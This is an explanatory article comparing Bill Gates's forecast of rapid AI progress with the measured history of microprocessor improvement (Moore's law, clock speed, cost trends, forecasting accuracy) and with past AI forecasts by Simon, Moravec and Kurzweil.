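# Will AI Improve Faster Than Computers Did After the Microprocessor? The Forecasts and Their Record

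## What did Bill Gates claim about AI and the microprocessor?

On 21 March 2023 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun* that innovations in artificial intelligence (AI) were "going to come much faster than what we experienced after the microprocessor breakthrough". The essay appeared on his personal website four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced AI to a mass public. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write computer code. Gates considered this technology as fundamental as the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. His claim about speed goes further, because it compares the future of AI with a period that historians and economists have already measured.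 Company leaders and researchers have made many similar forecasts, some of which are now old enough to compare with events.

A microprocessor puts a computer's central processor, the part that does arithmetic and carries out a program's instructions, on a single silicon chip. In the 1960s engineers built that part from many separate chips spread over several circuit boards. Intel began selling its single-chip version, the 4004, in November 1971. It had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches a chip uses to calculate, and Intel says it matched the computing power of a room-sized machine from 1946. Historians still disagree about who made the first microprocessor, and *Who Invented the Microprocessor?* (Laws, 2018) attributes this to the lack of an agreed definition. The 4004 was commercially useful because customers could program the same chip for different products, such as calculators, terminals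 and measuring instruments. More powerful chips followed by 1974. A cheap microprocessor, the 6502, made possible the personal computers of Apple, Atari and Commodore, according to the Computer History Museum's *1971*, and a later Intel chip went into the IBM PC.

### The argument from numbers of people

Just before the forecast, Gates explained why he expected AI innovations to come faster. In the early days of personal computing, he recalled, the software industry was so small that most of its members could fit on stage at a conference. By 2023 it was global, and "a huge portion" of it was turning its attention to AI. He assumed, without saying so, that a technology progresses faster when more people work on it.

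Historical figures support Gates on size. Campbell-Kelly (1995), in *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990*, put the yearly sales of all American software firms at less than $0.5 billion in 1970 and about $2 billion in 1979. Microsoft's turnover in 1980 was $8 million, and almost all the new firms writing programs for personal computers in the late 1970s were start-ups of two or three people. The market research firm SlashData, in *Global Developer Population* (2025), estimates that there are now 48.4 million software developers worldwide. The image of the conference stage exaggerates the contrast a little, since it fits only the personal-computer branch of the industry. A single contractor, the System Development Corporation, already had 700 programmers working on an American air-defence system in the 1950s (Campbell-Kelly, 1995). Gates did not say how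 many of today's developers were moving to AI.

The unsaid premise is where the argument is weakest. Many economic models treat the rate of progress as a product of two terms:

rate of progress = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Gates's argument is about the number of researchers, but the progress each one makes can fall as that number rises, and in chips it did. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that achieving this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributes about one-eighteenth as much to it. This is a problem for Gates's argument because the technology he chose for comparison needed far more researchers just to keep improving at the same rate.

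The most obvious explanation for this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is that researchers find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones for their successors. People working on the same problem at the same time also tend to duplicate one another's work. The paper cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of this apparent duplication instead reflects a drop in average ability, since the most able people go into research first and a growing field then has to recruit more widely. Research also needs experiments. In AI, experiments use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, so a thousand extra developers may add little if they all have to wait for the same machines.

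Gates could still be right, because easy ideas may still be plentiful in a young field, and a large enough workforce can more than offset a fall in productivity. The steady gains after 1971 also came largely from people who designed and manufactured chips, whereas Gates counted people who write software, and this mismatch could strengthen or weaken his claim. The number of people alone cannot settle the question, so one has to measure the pace of improvement itself. Gates has since moved away from the comparison. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he argued that the analogy with earlier technological revolutions breaks down.

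### The biology exam

His confidence in 2023 seems to have come more from a demonstration than from the size of the industry. Gates had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In mid-2022 he challenged them to train a system that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American secondary-school students take for university credit and which is marked from 1 to 5. The system had to answer questions it had not been specifically trained to answer. Gates chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as recall of facts, and he expected the challenge to take OpenAI two or three years.

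That September, OpenAI showed him a version of its GPT language model that answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and then wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the test a 5. Someone then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room could have given. He concluded that he had seen the most important advance since the graphical user interface, the windows and icons he first saw in 1980. Four years later, he still named the OpenAI demonstration as one of three times technology had truly stunned him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

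Accounts differ on how long OpenAI took. In his essay, Gates wrote "just a few months". *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI race (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), puts it at five months and adds that Gates had told OpenAI over dinner that he doubted large language models could work at all. In a later conversation that Microsoft published, Gates said it took about six months, and he attributed the answer the model got totally wrong to its weak mathematics. The longest of these estimates, six months, is a quarter of the shortest time he had allowed.

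OpenAI published results for the finished model in the same month as Gates's essay. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a 5 in AP Biology, which places the model between the 85th and 100th percentile of human candidates. The range is wide because many students receive the top mark. About 1% of the biology questions had appeared in the model's training text, and its mark without them was still a 5.

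The episode shows that a particular result arrived much sooner than one well-informed person expected. Progress may have been unusually quick, or OpenAI may have been most of the way there when Gates set the challenge, without his knowing it. A top mark in an exam also doesn't show that a system can do a biologist's job. The exam served as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. Benchmarks measure what a system can do under test conditions, not whether people go on to use it or for what purpose.

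### Three meanings of "faster"

Gates predicted faster "innovations", which have no unit of measurement. His next sentence, about how distant the pre-AI period would soon seem to people who use computers, did not make the claim more specific. Hetzner (2023), in *Bill Gates predicts A.I. will change the world more and faster*, reported the essay a day later and interpreted the claim in two ways, as a forecast of how quickly AI would transform society and as a forecast that advances in AI would exceed those in computing power. Either forecast could come true without the other. The claim can be read in three ways.

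The capability reading is that AI systems gain new abilities faster than computers did. The evidence would be the change over several years in benchmark scores, or in the length of the tasks that a system can finish without help. This would be compared with measures of what chips could do, such as calculations per second.

To measure how quickly the price of AI falls, one would choose a fixed standard of performance, such as a certain score on a certain exam, and record the cost of reaching it with an AI system each year. The equivalent for computers is the fall in the cost of a fixed amount of calculation after 1971.

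The reading that matters most to people outside the industry concerns a technology's effects on work, output and daily life. Testing it would require data on how many people and firms use AI, for how much of their work, and whether they produce more per hour as a result. The fair comparison is with the personal computer at the same age, which requires a starting date for each technology. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971. AI's starting date could be the release of ChatGPT in 2022 or research many years older, and the later date makes AI look faster.

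Chips got better and cheaper for decades, but Gates admitted in his essay that computers had not had the effect on education that many in the industry had hoped for, and had made no meaningful difference to any measure of students' achievement. He also expected health care to adopt AI more slowly than other fields, because medical systems need careful testing and regulation, however capable they are.

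To compare a chip with a language model one also needs a common way to express speed. The usual one is the doubling time: how long a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate takes to double. If the doubling time is T months, the quantity grows over t months by a factor of 2^(t/T), and so over one year by

yearly factor = 2^(12/T)

Moore's law, with a doubling time of 24 months, gives an annual growth factor of 2^(12/24), or about 1.41. Growth of 41% a year compounds to a factor of 32 in ten years. For a falling price, the same formula with a halving time gives the factor to divide the price by each year.

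Doubling times suit quantities that have no ceiling, such as transistor counts or compute, but not exam scores. A model that goes from 45% to 90% has doubled its score and cannot double it again, however much it improves. The share of people who use a technology is also capped at 100%, so for effects it is often better to compare how many years each technology took to reach a given share.

### What the essay lets a reader check

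Gates gave no date or measure for his comparison with the microprocessor. He was more definite elsewhere in the essay. In a post that November, he added a date for personal agents, software assistants that act on a user's behalf, predicting that software would "change completely" within five years (Fortune, 2023).

| Gates's statement | His timing | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Developers largely fix faults such as invented facts and wrong answers to maths problems | "less than two years and possibly much faster" | Before March 2025 |
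| People use personal agents in place of separate apps | No date in the essay; five years in the November post | By November 2028 |
| AI-driven software revolutionises teaching and learning | Five to ten years | 2028 to 2033 |
| Strong AI arrives | "a decade away or a century away" | 2033 to 2123 |

These statements cover all three readings. The one about faults concerns capability. Gates gave the example of a model that recommends nonexistent hotels when asked for travel advice, and he attributed wrong answers in mathematics to difficulty with abstract reasoning. He did not say how rare such errors would have to become to count as "largely fixed". The personal agent depended on price, at least in March 2023. Gates imagined an assistant that reads its owner's email, knows about meetings, handles scheduling and shopping, and works across all the owner's devices, but he wrote that the cost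 of training and running the models still ruled it out. The statement about education concerns effects, and it is a demanding one given what he had just said about computers in schools.

Gates used "strong AI" to mean a powerful form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software "capable of learning any task or subject". He later set a stricter standard, a system that can do everything a human brain can, with no practical limit on its memory or speed. Other forecasters define AGI differently, often less strictly, so two people who give the same year may be predicting different things. In March 2023, Gates expected very fast innovation in AI but had almost no view on when machines would match the human mind. His range was so wide that only an arrival before about 2033 would contradict it. He also wrote that none of the breakthroughs of the previous few months had brought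 strong AI substantially closer.

Gates also predicted in the essay, without giving dates, that people would eventually control computers mainly by writing requests in plain language and that AI would "dramatically accelerate" medical breakthroughs. Without dates, neither prediction can be shown to be late. His claim that health care would adopt AI more slowly than other fields is easier to test, because it only requires comparing adoption rates.

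## How fast did computing advance after the microprocessor, and who foresaw it?

Products built on the microprocessor reached the public over about twenty years. Hobbyists could buy the Altair 8800, a computer kit, from January 1975, three years after Intel's 4004, the first microprocessor, went on sale. IBM announced its PC in August 1981 and hoped to sell 250,000 in five years, but sold many times that number. Xerox had built a computer with a graphical screen for its own researchers in 1973, but most buyers first saw windows and icons on Apple's Macintosh in 1984, or on an office PC after Microsoft released Windows 3.0 in 1990. Tim Berners-Lee opened the World Wide Web to the public in 1991, and the Mosaic browser made it popular in 1993, 22 years after the 4004 went on sale.

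### The measured rates

The chips themselves improved more regularly. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's head of chip architecture, plotted every new Intel design from the 4004 to the Pentium 4 of 2000 and reported that the number of transistors had doubled every 1.96 years. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021), Burg and Ausubel started earlier, in 1959, with the first commercial planar transistor (a flat type made on the surface of a piece of silicon), and found a doubling every 14 months at first and every 25 months later.

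Some of that growth came from larger chips, whose area doubled about every eight years. When Burg and Ausubel counted transistors per square millimetre instead, the later doubling time lengthened to 33 months. Density also rose in waves, growing at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changing for three or more. Growth rates measured over short periods could therefore vary widely.

More transistors don't automatically make a computer faster, so engineers also time computers running standard programs. The textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* puts the gain in speed at about 25% a year for the first 25 years of electronic computers and about 35% once the microprocessor arrived in the late 1970s. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts it at more than 50% a year from the mid-1980s, or roughly a hundredfold in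 ten years. That pace lasted until about 2004.

The best long price series are for components. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data on 66 technologies. The cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year over 38 years, and the costs of memory chips and hard disks fell at similar rates. DNA sequencing was the only one of the 66 that got cheaper faster than hard disks. No technology outside electronics and genomics got cheaper by more than about 11% a year. The price of a calculation must have fallen even faster than the price of a transistor while clock speeds were rising, because each transistor also did more work per second.

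| Quantity | Period | Yearly factor | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on new Intel processor designs | 1971–2000 | × 1.42 | 24 months |
| Speed on standard programs, before the microprocessor | First 25 years of computers | × 1.25 | 37 months |
| Speed on standard programs, early microprocessors | From the late 1970s | × 1.35 | 28 months |
| Speed on standard programs, later microprocessors | Mid-1980s to 2004 | more than × 1.5 | under 21 months |
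| Cost of a transistor | 38 years of data | ÷ 1.65 | 17 months |
| Cost of computer memory (DRAM) | 37 years of data | ÷ 1.57 | 18 months |
| Cost of hard-disk storage | 20 years of data | ÷ 1.79 | 14 months |

The number of transistors on the largest chips has grown at the same rate for more than half a century. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin, an AI processor it announced in January, has 336 billion transistors. That is 27 doublings from the 4004's 2,300 in 54 years, or one every two years. Rubin is made of two large pieces of silicon joined to work as one chip, but counting only half of its transistors lengthens the doubling time by less than a month.

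Ordinary processors have done less well. By 2018 Intel's had roughly a fifteenth of the transistors they would have had if the number had doubled every two years since 1971. Rubin is also very large and expensive, whereas the original version of Moore's law concerned the cheapest way to make a component.

### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor when a trade magazine asked him to predict the next ten years of his industry. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) started from manufacturing costs. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each becomes cheaper. But every added component also raises the chance of a defect that ruins the whole chip. The cost per component is lowest at the number of components where these two effects balance.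 In 1965 that number was about 50, and it had been roughly doubling every year.

Moore drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Extending it gave about 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, close to 2^16, or sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor in 1959. He expected about 1,000 components by 1970, which is a little cautious, since doubling 50 components every year from 1965 gives 1,600. He also expected the cost of each component to fall to a tenth by then. He mentioned home computers, automatic controls for cars and "personal portable communications equipment" as uses for such chips, but gave no dates for them.

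Moore extrapolated from five data points to a thousandfold increase in ten years, or ten doublings. The industry managed nine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so his forecast was too high by a factor of two.

By 1975 he had co-founded Intel, and he went back to the trend to ask what had caused it. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three parts:

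65,000 ≈ 20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverer design)

Moore called the third part "cleverness", meaning wasting less of the surface on wiring and on gaps between components. It had contributed more than either of the others, but it was nearly used up. The newest memory chips had so little empty space left that he thought better design could contribute at most another factor of four. He saw no such limit ahead for chip size or line width. Those two alone had given a 640-fold increase in sixteen years, or a doubling every 21 months. Moore wrote that the rate "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade.

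This second forecast was better than the first, because Moore knew why the trend would slow and by roughly how much. Gelsinger later measured a doubling time of 1.96 years, and Burg and Ausubel measured 25 months, both very close to Moore's forecast. He was a little early in expecting chips with several million components within ten years. Memory chips had about two million in the mid-1980s, and Intel's main processor of 1985 had 275,000 transistors.

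### Why clock speed stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's PC chips went from 5 million steps a second in 1979 to 3.8 billion (3.8 gigahertz, or GHz) in 2004. Gruener noted this increase of more than 750 times when it ended, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. It averaged about 30% a year.

Smaller transistors made this possible without overheating. Most of the heat that a chip gave off in those years came from switching transistors on and off:

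heat per unit of area = N × C × V² × f

Here N is the number of transistors in that area, C the capacitance of each (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V the voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers make every length on the chip 1.4 times smaller, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so N doubles, and C falls by a factor of 1.4. Engineers can also lower V by a factor of 1.4, which halves V², and the smaller transistors can switch 1.4 times as fast. The product of these changes is 2 × 1/1.4 × 1/2 × 1.4 = 1, so the chip has twice the transistors, runs 40% faster and gets no hotter. Moore pointed out in 1965 that shrinking allowed higher speed for the same power per unit area, and Robert Dennard of IBM worked out the full rules in 1974.

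The scheme depends on lowering the voltage. Intel went from 5 volts in the Pentium of 1993 to 1.7 volts in the Pentium 4 of 2000, but a transistor that works at a very low voltage also leaks current when it is supposed to be off. By then the transistor's thinnest layers were only five or six atoms thick, which made the leak worse. Once the voltage stops falling, each new generation produces twice as much heat from the same area as the one before.

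In February 2001, Gelsinger warned a conference of chip engineers that if the industry carried on as before, processors would reach the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface some five years later (The Register, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, 2001). Intel was partly to blame, because it had sacrificed efficiency for higher frequencies.

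Intel gave up the pursuit of higher clock speeds in 2004. It first scrapped Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4, apparently because of power consumption, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. In October it cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 and stayed at 3.8 GHz. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) predicted that Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006, but Intel's first desktop chip with a standard speed of 4 GHz came in 2014.

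Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones to put two or more complete processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores can do twice the work only if the program divides evenly between them. If even 1% of a task has to run one step at a time, 64 cores finish it at most 39 times faster than one. Heat was still a limit, so designers had to leave parts of the chip idle or slow them down. By the late 2010s, the speed of an ordinary processor on standard programs was improving by only a few per cent a year.

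For about thirty years, transistor count, clock speed and price all improved together, and people used "Moore's law" loosely for all three. Then computers largely stopped getting faster in the way buyers expected, although transistor counts kept growing as Moore's law predicted.

### The industry's own forecasts

Intel made forecasts in 1989, 2000 and 2001 that each gave a transistor count and a clock speed. Gelsinger recalled the 1989 forecast and made the 2001 one. *The future of Intel's manufacturing processes* (Shimpi, 2000) includes the 2000 forecast in a list of facts that Intel supplied.

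| Forecast made | For | Transistors: forecast | Transistors: actual | Clock speed: forecast | Clock speed: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2000 | 50 million | 42 million | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| December 2000 | 2005 | 400 million or more | about 230 million | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| February 2001 | 2010 | 1 billion | 1.2 billion | 20 to 30 GHz | under 4 GHz |

*Actual figures are for Intel's desktop processors.*

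The transistor forecasts were good. The worst, for 2005, was too high by a factor of less than two. The clock-speed forecasts were first about six times too low and then up to eight times too high. In 1989 Intel extrapolated from a period when clock speeds had flattened, but they rose fiftyfold in the following decade. Intel then extrapolated from that exceptional decade in its next forecasts.

The 2001 forecast is odd because it comes at the end of the paper in which Gelsinger explained why clock speed could not keep rising as before and proposed the right remedy, several processors on one chip. He apparently assumed that engineers would get around the limit on clock speed, as they had got around other obstacles. Around the start of 2003, Intel still expected to ship processors of 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade, according to Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz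 processors*.

In a 2004 talk to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gates said he expected Moore's law to hold for another "10 to 15 years". eWeek, reporting the talk, defined the law as a doubling of processing power every 18 months, which multiplies speed by about 100 in ten years. By that definition the forecast failed almost at once, because single processors fell behind that pace the same year. It did much better as a forecast of transistor counts, since the largest chips of 2014 to 2019 were still close to the trend of doubling every two years, although Intel's ordinary processors had fallen well behind it. Gates also said that storage was improving faster than microprocessors, which agrees with the long-run prices above.

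People have also announced the end of Moore's law many times, and many of the disputes arise because speakers mean different quantities. In 2004 IBM's chief chip technologist, Bernard Meyerson, said "Classical scaling is dead," according to a news report summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*. He meant the practice of making chips faster simply by shrinking them, and he was right. Moore himself, quoted in InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay 'Forever'* in the early 2000s, saw no sign of a slowdown but found the way forward unclear once features got smaller than 30 nanometres. Manufacturers reached about that size in 2010 and have kept packing transistors more densely since. In 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, declared the law dead, while Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, said it was alive. Huang was talking mostly about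 cost, and Gelsinger about the number of transistors.

### What other technologies show about extrapolation

Chips are a single case, and people remember Moore's forecast because it came true. A fairer test would make the same kind of forecast for many technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62, from memory chips to beer. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available by some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

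Two of the six formulas they tried matter most here. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Wright's law forecast only slightly better, because production of nearly all these technologies had grown exponentially, and in that case the two formulas give the same curve. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), confirmed this small advantage and found that the two usually err in the same direction, so their agreement is no extra reason for confidence. Their forecasts would diverge only if production growth suddenly sped up or slowed down.

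Gates said in 2010 that exponential improvement is rare and that people had been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". Nagy and colleagues quote him, but their data show that many technologies improve exponentially and that computing stands out for how fast it does so.

Farmer and Lafond then worked out how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a drift: each year it moves by the average trend plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's usual yearly variation, is

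(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m comes from a slight error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with each year the line is extended. This second term dominates when the record is short. With only five yearly changes, the expected squared error is 2.4 at one year ahead, 60 at ten years and 200 at twenty.

They checked the formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts. Errors grew with the horizon as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this made the formula fit the data.

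Applied to the transistor's full 38-year record, the corrected formula gives a central forecast that transistors will become about 150 times cheaper over the next ten years. The typical error is a factor of about three in either direction, so anything from 45 to 480 times cheaper would be unsurprising. Even the lower end of that range is a very large change, which is why extrapolation can be useful despite being imprecise.

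The study also found two reasons why fast-improving technologies are harder to forecast. The faster a technology's cost fell, the more that rate varied from year to year. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied beyond about eleven years, though there is little data for forecasts that long.

The sample makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs showed no significant fall, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The results therefore show how far to trust a trend in a technology already known to be improving. They also cover only cost. The cost of a transistor kept falling after clock speeds stopped rising in 2004, so a study of this kind would hardly have shown the change.

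### Did the industry make the law come true?

People have long suspected that Moore's law was more a plan than a prediction. When an engineering society's newsletter reprinted Moore's article in 2006, the abstract described the law as "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Designers have to start work on a chip years before the factory that will make it is ready, and the firms that build the factory's machines have to start even earlier. If they all expect twice as many transistors in two years, each can invest on the assumption that the others will deliver, and a company that falls behind schedule loses customers. A new factory cost well over $2 billion by 2001, and Fortune's *Intel's 10 billion gamble* described the company's investment as a bet on Moore's law.

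The price data offer some support for the idea that the industry worked to a common timetable, which would make transistor prices fall more steadily. The pattern across all the technologies in Farmer and Lafond implies a yearly variation of about 0.40, on their logarithmic scale, for a technology that got cheaper as quickly as transistors did. The actual variation for transistors was 0.24. But memory chips, made by much the same industry, varied about as much as the pattern implies.

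Planning can't be the whole explanation, since many of the chemicals and household goods in these studies also improved at steady rates without a famous law to guide them. Even with planning, the industry kept to its timetable only by employing many times more researchers, as Bloom and colleagues found. Clock speed shows the limits of planning most clearly. Intel had a public target of 10 GHz, the same engineers and the same money, but it stopped at 3.8 GHz.

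## What did faster chips lead people to expect of AI?

The first forecasts of human-level AI are older than the microprocessor. In a 1957 lecture, published in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. They had recently helped write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. The table gives their wording as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). It also includes a later forecast by Simon and one by Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced both to the original texts.

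| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | In 1996 a program proved a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years, though a person had proposed it |
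| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Computers composed music, but critics reached no such verdict |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about them | 1967 | Some did, most did not |
| Simon, 1960: in twenty years machines will have the technical ability to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
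| Minsky, 1967: within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | The 1990s | Missed |

Simon's twenty-year forecast is usually dated to 1965, but that is when he reprinted it. He thought machines would be technically able to do all the work people do, and by 1980 they were nowhere near that. He didn't predict that they would take all of it, because in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a more extreme forecast to Minsky, that machines would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless with facts, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

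In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, Simon still defended his four predictions, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again. The chess event he predicted did happen, but it took forty years instead of ten.

Some of these pioneers thought computers might already be fast enough. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match a person's intelligence in fairly broad areas. That machine carried out fewer than a million instructions per second. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, believed that existing computers were adequate and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, his former student Hans Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

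By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was and stopped giving dates. One collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match the brain's, and two were by Hans Moravec.

### Moravec's calculation

In the early 1970s Moravec was programming a Stanford computer to judge depth from pairs of images, and found it hopelessly slow. He concluded that AI lacked computing power and tried to work out how much it needed. The best-known version of his answer is in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998).

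He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and engineers had written robot-vision programs that did a similar job. A retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching a retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

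The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If its tissue does the same amount of computing per unit of volume, matching the whole brain takes

1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions per second

The trend in computer speed then turns this figure into a date. If the brain needs B instructions per second, today's computers manage C, and the speed available at a given price doubles every T years, then

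years to wait = T × log₂(B / C)

AI programs in 1998 ran at about 500 million instructions per second. Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 200,000 times that speed, or 17.6 doublings. He reported a doubling time of two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, computers would match the brain in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. He settled on the 2020s for a computer costing about $1,000 to do so, since he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people.

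The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, so even a large error in Moravec's figure for the brain moves the date only modestly. If his figure was ten times too low, the date comes 3.3 doublings later, or five years at 18 months each. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it multiplies the whole wait.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer running at about 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, the estimate is right if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but he had no separate evidence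 for the fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

He had already changed his forecast considerably by then. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs 1 trillion operations per second, and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new microprocessors. In the mid-1980s he raised the estimate to 10 trillion and expected a $10,000 computer to match it by 2020 or 2030. His 1998 forecast was for ten times as much power at a tenth of the price, yet the date hardly changed, because the cost of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

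Moravec also blamed slow computers for the pioneers' failure. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those running AI programs stayed at about 1 million instructions per second, which on Moravec's scale matched the brain of an insect. Funding was tight, and laboratories used the gains to buy cheaper machines and more of them. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country. The timing fits his explanation well. Researchers were also turning from hand-written rules to programs that learn from examples, which Moravec attributed to faster machines.

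The hardware arrived roughly when he said it would. In 2022 NVIDIA began selling a graphics card, the RTX 4090, that does about 83 trillion arithmetic operations per second. It cost $1,599, less than $1,000 in 1998 money. The comparison is loose, because a graphics card does many simple calculations at once and needs a computer around it. But in 2022 nobody could make one do everything a person does.

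### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for a machine that reads print aloud, applied the same reasoning to technology as a whole. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he proposed a law of accelerating returns, which held that each generation of technology provides the tools for making the next, so progress keeps speeding up. His main evidence was the amount of calculation that $1,000 could buy, which had grown since 1900 across five kinds of machine, from electromechanical calculators to chips. Its doubling time had fallen from about three years to about one. Kurzweil regarded Moore's law as the latest part of this longer trend and expected some other technology to continue it once chips reached their limits.

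He estimated the brain's power from its cells instead of the retina:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 20,000 trillion calculations per second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but at one doubling a year it delays the date by less than eight years. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2019. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2005 he predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition.

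The hardware forecast for 2019 failed. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 that year was between a hundred and over a thousand times slower than forecast, depending on how precise the calculations had to be. The doubling time had stopped shrinking, although his law required it to continue.

Kurzweil's general record looks very different depending on who grades it. In his 1999 book, he made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of those for 2009 and judged 127, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 independently, and their verdicts split about evenly between right and wrong. The book became one of five case studies in Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Armstrong also had 34 volunteers grade 105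 of the statements about 2019, and they found more than half plainly false.

The wording of the predictions leaves room for such disagreement. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Dictation programs were on sale by then and worked fairly well, but nearly everyone still typed. A grader who asks whether the technology existed will score the prediction higher than one who asks whether most people used it. The blog Cold Takes described a wide search for systematic evidence on futurists' records, which found mainly that the records are hard to judge.

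### From hardware to ability

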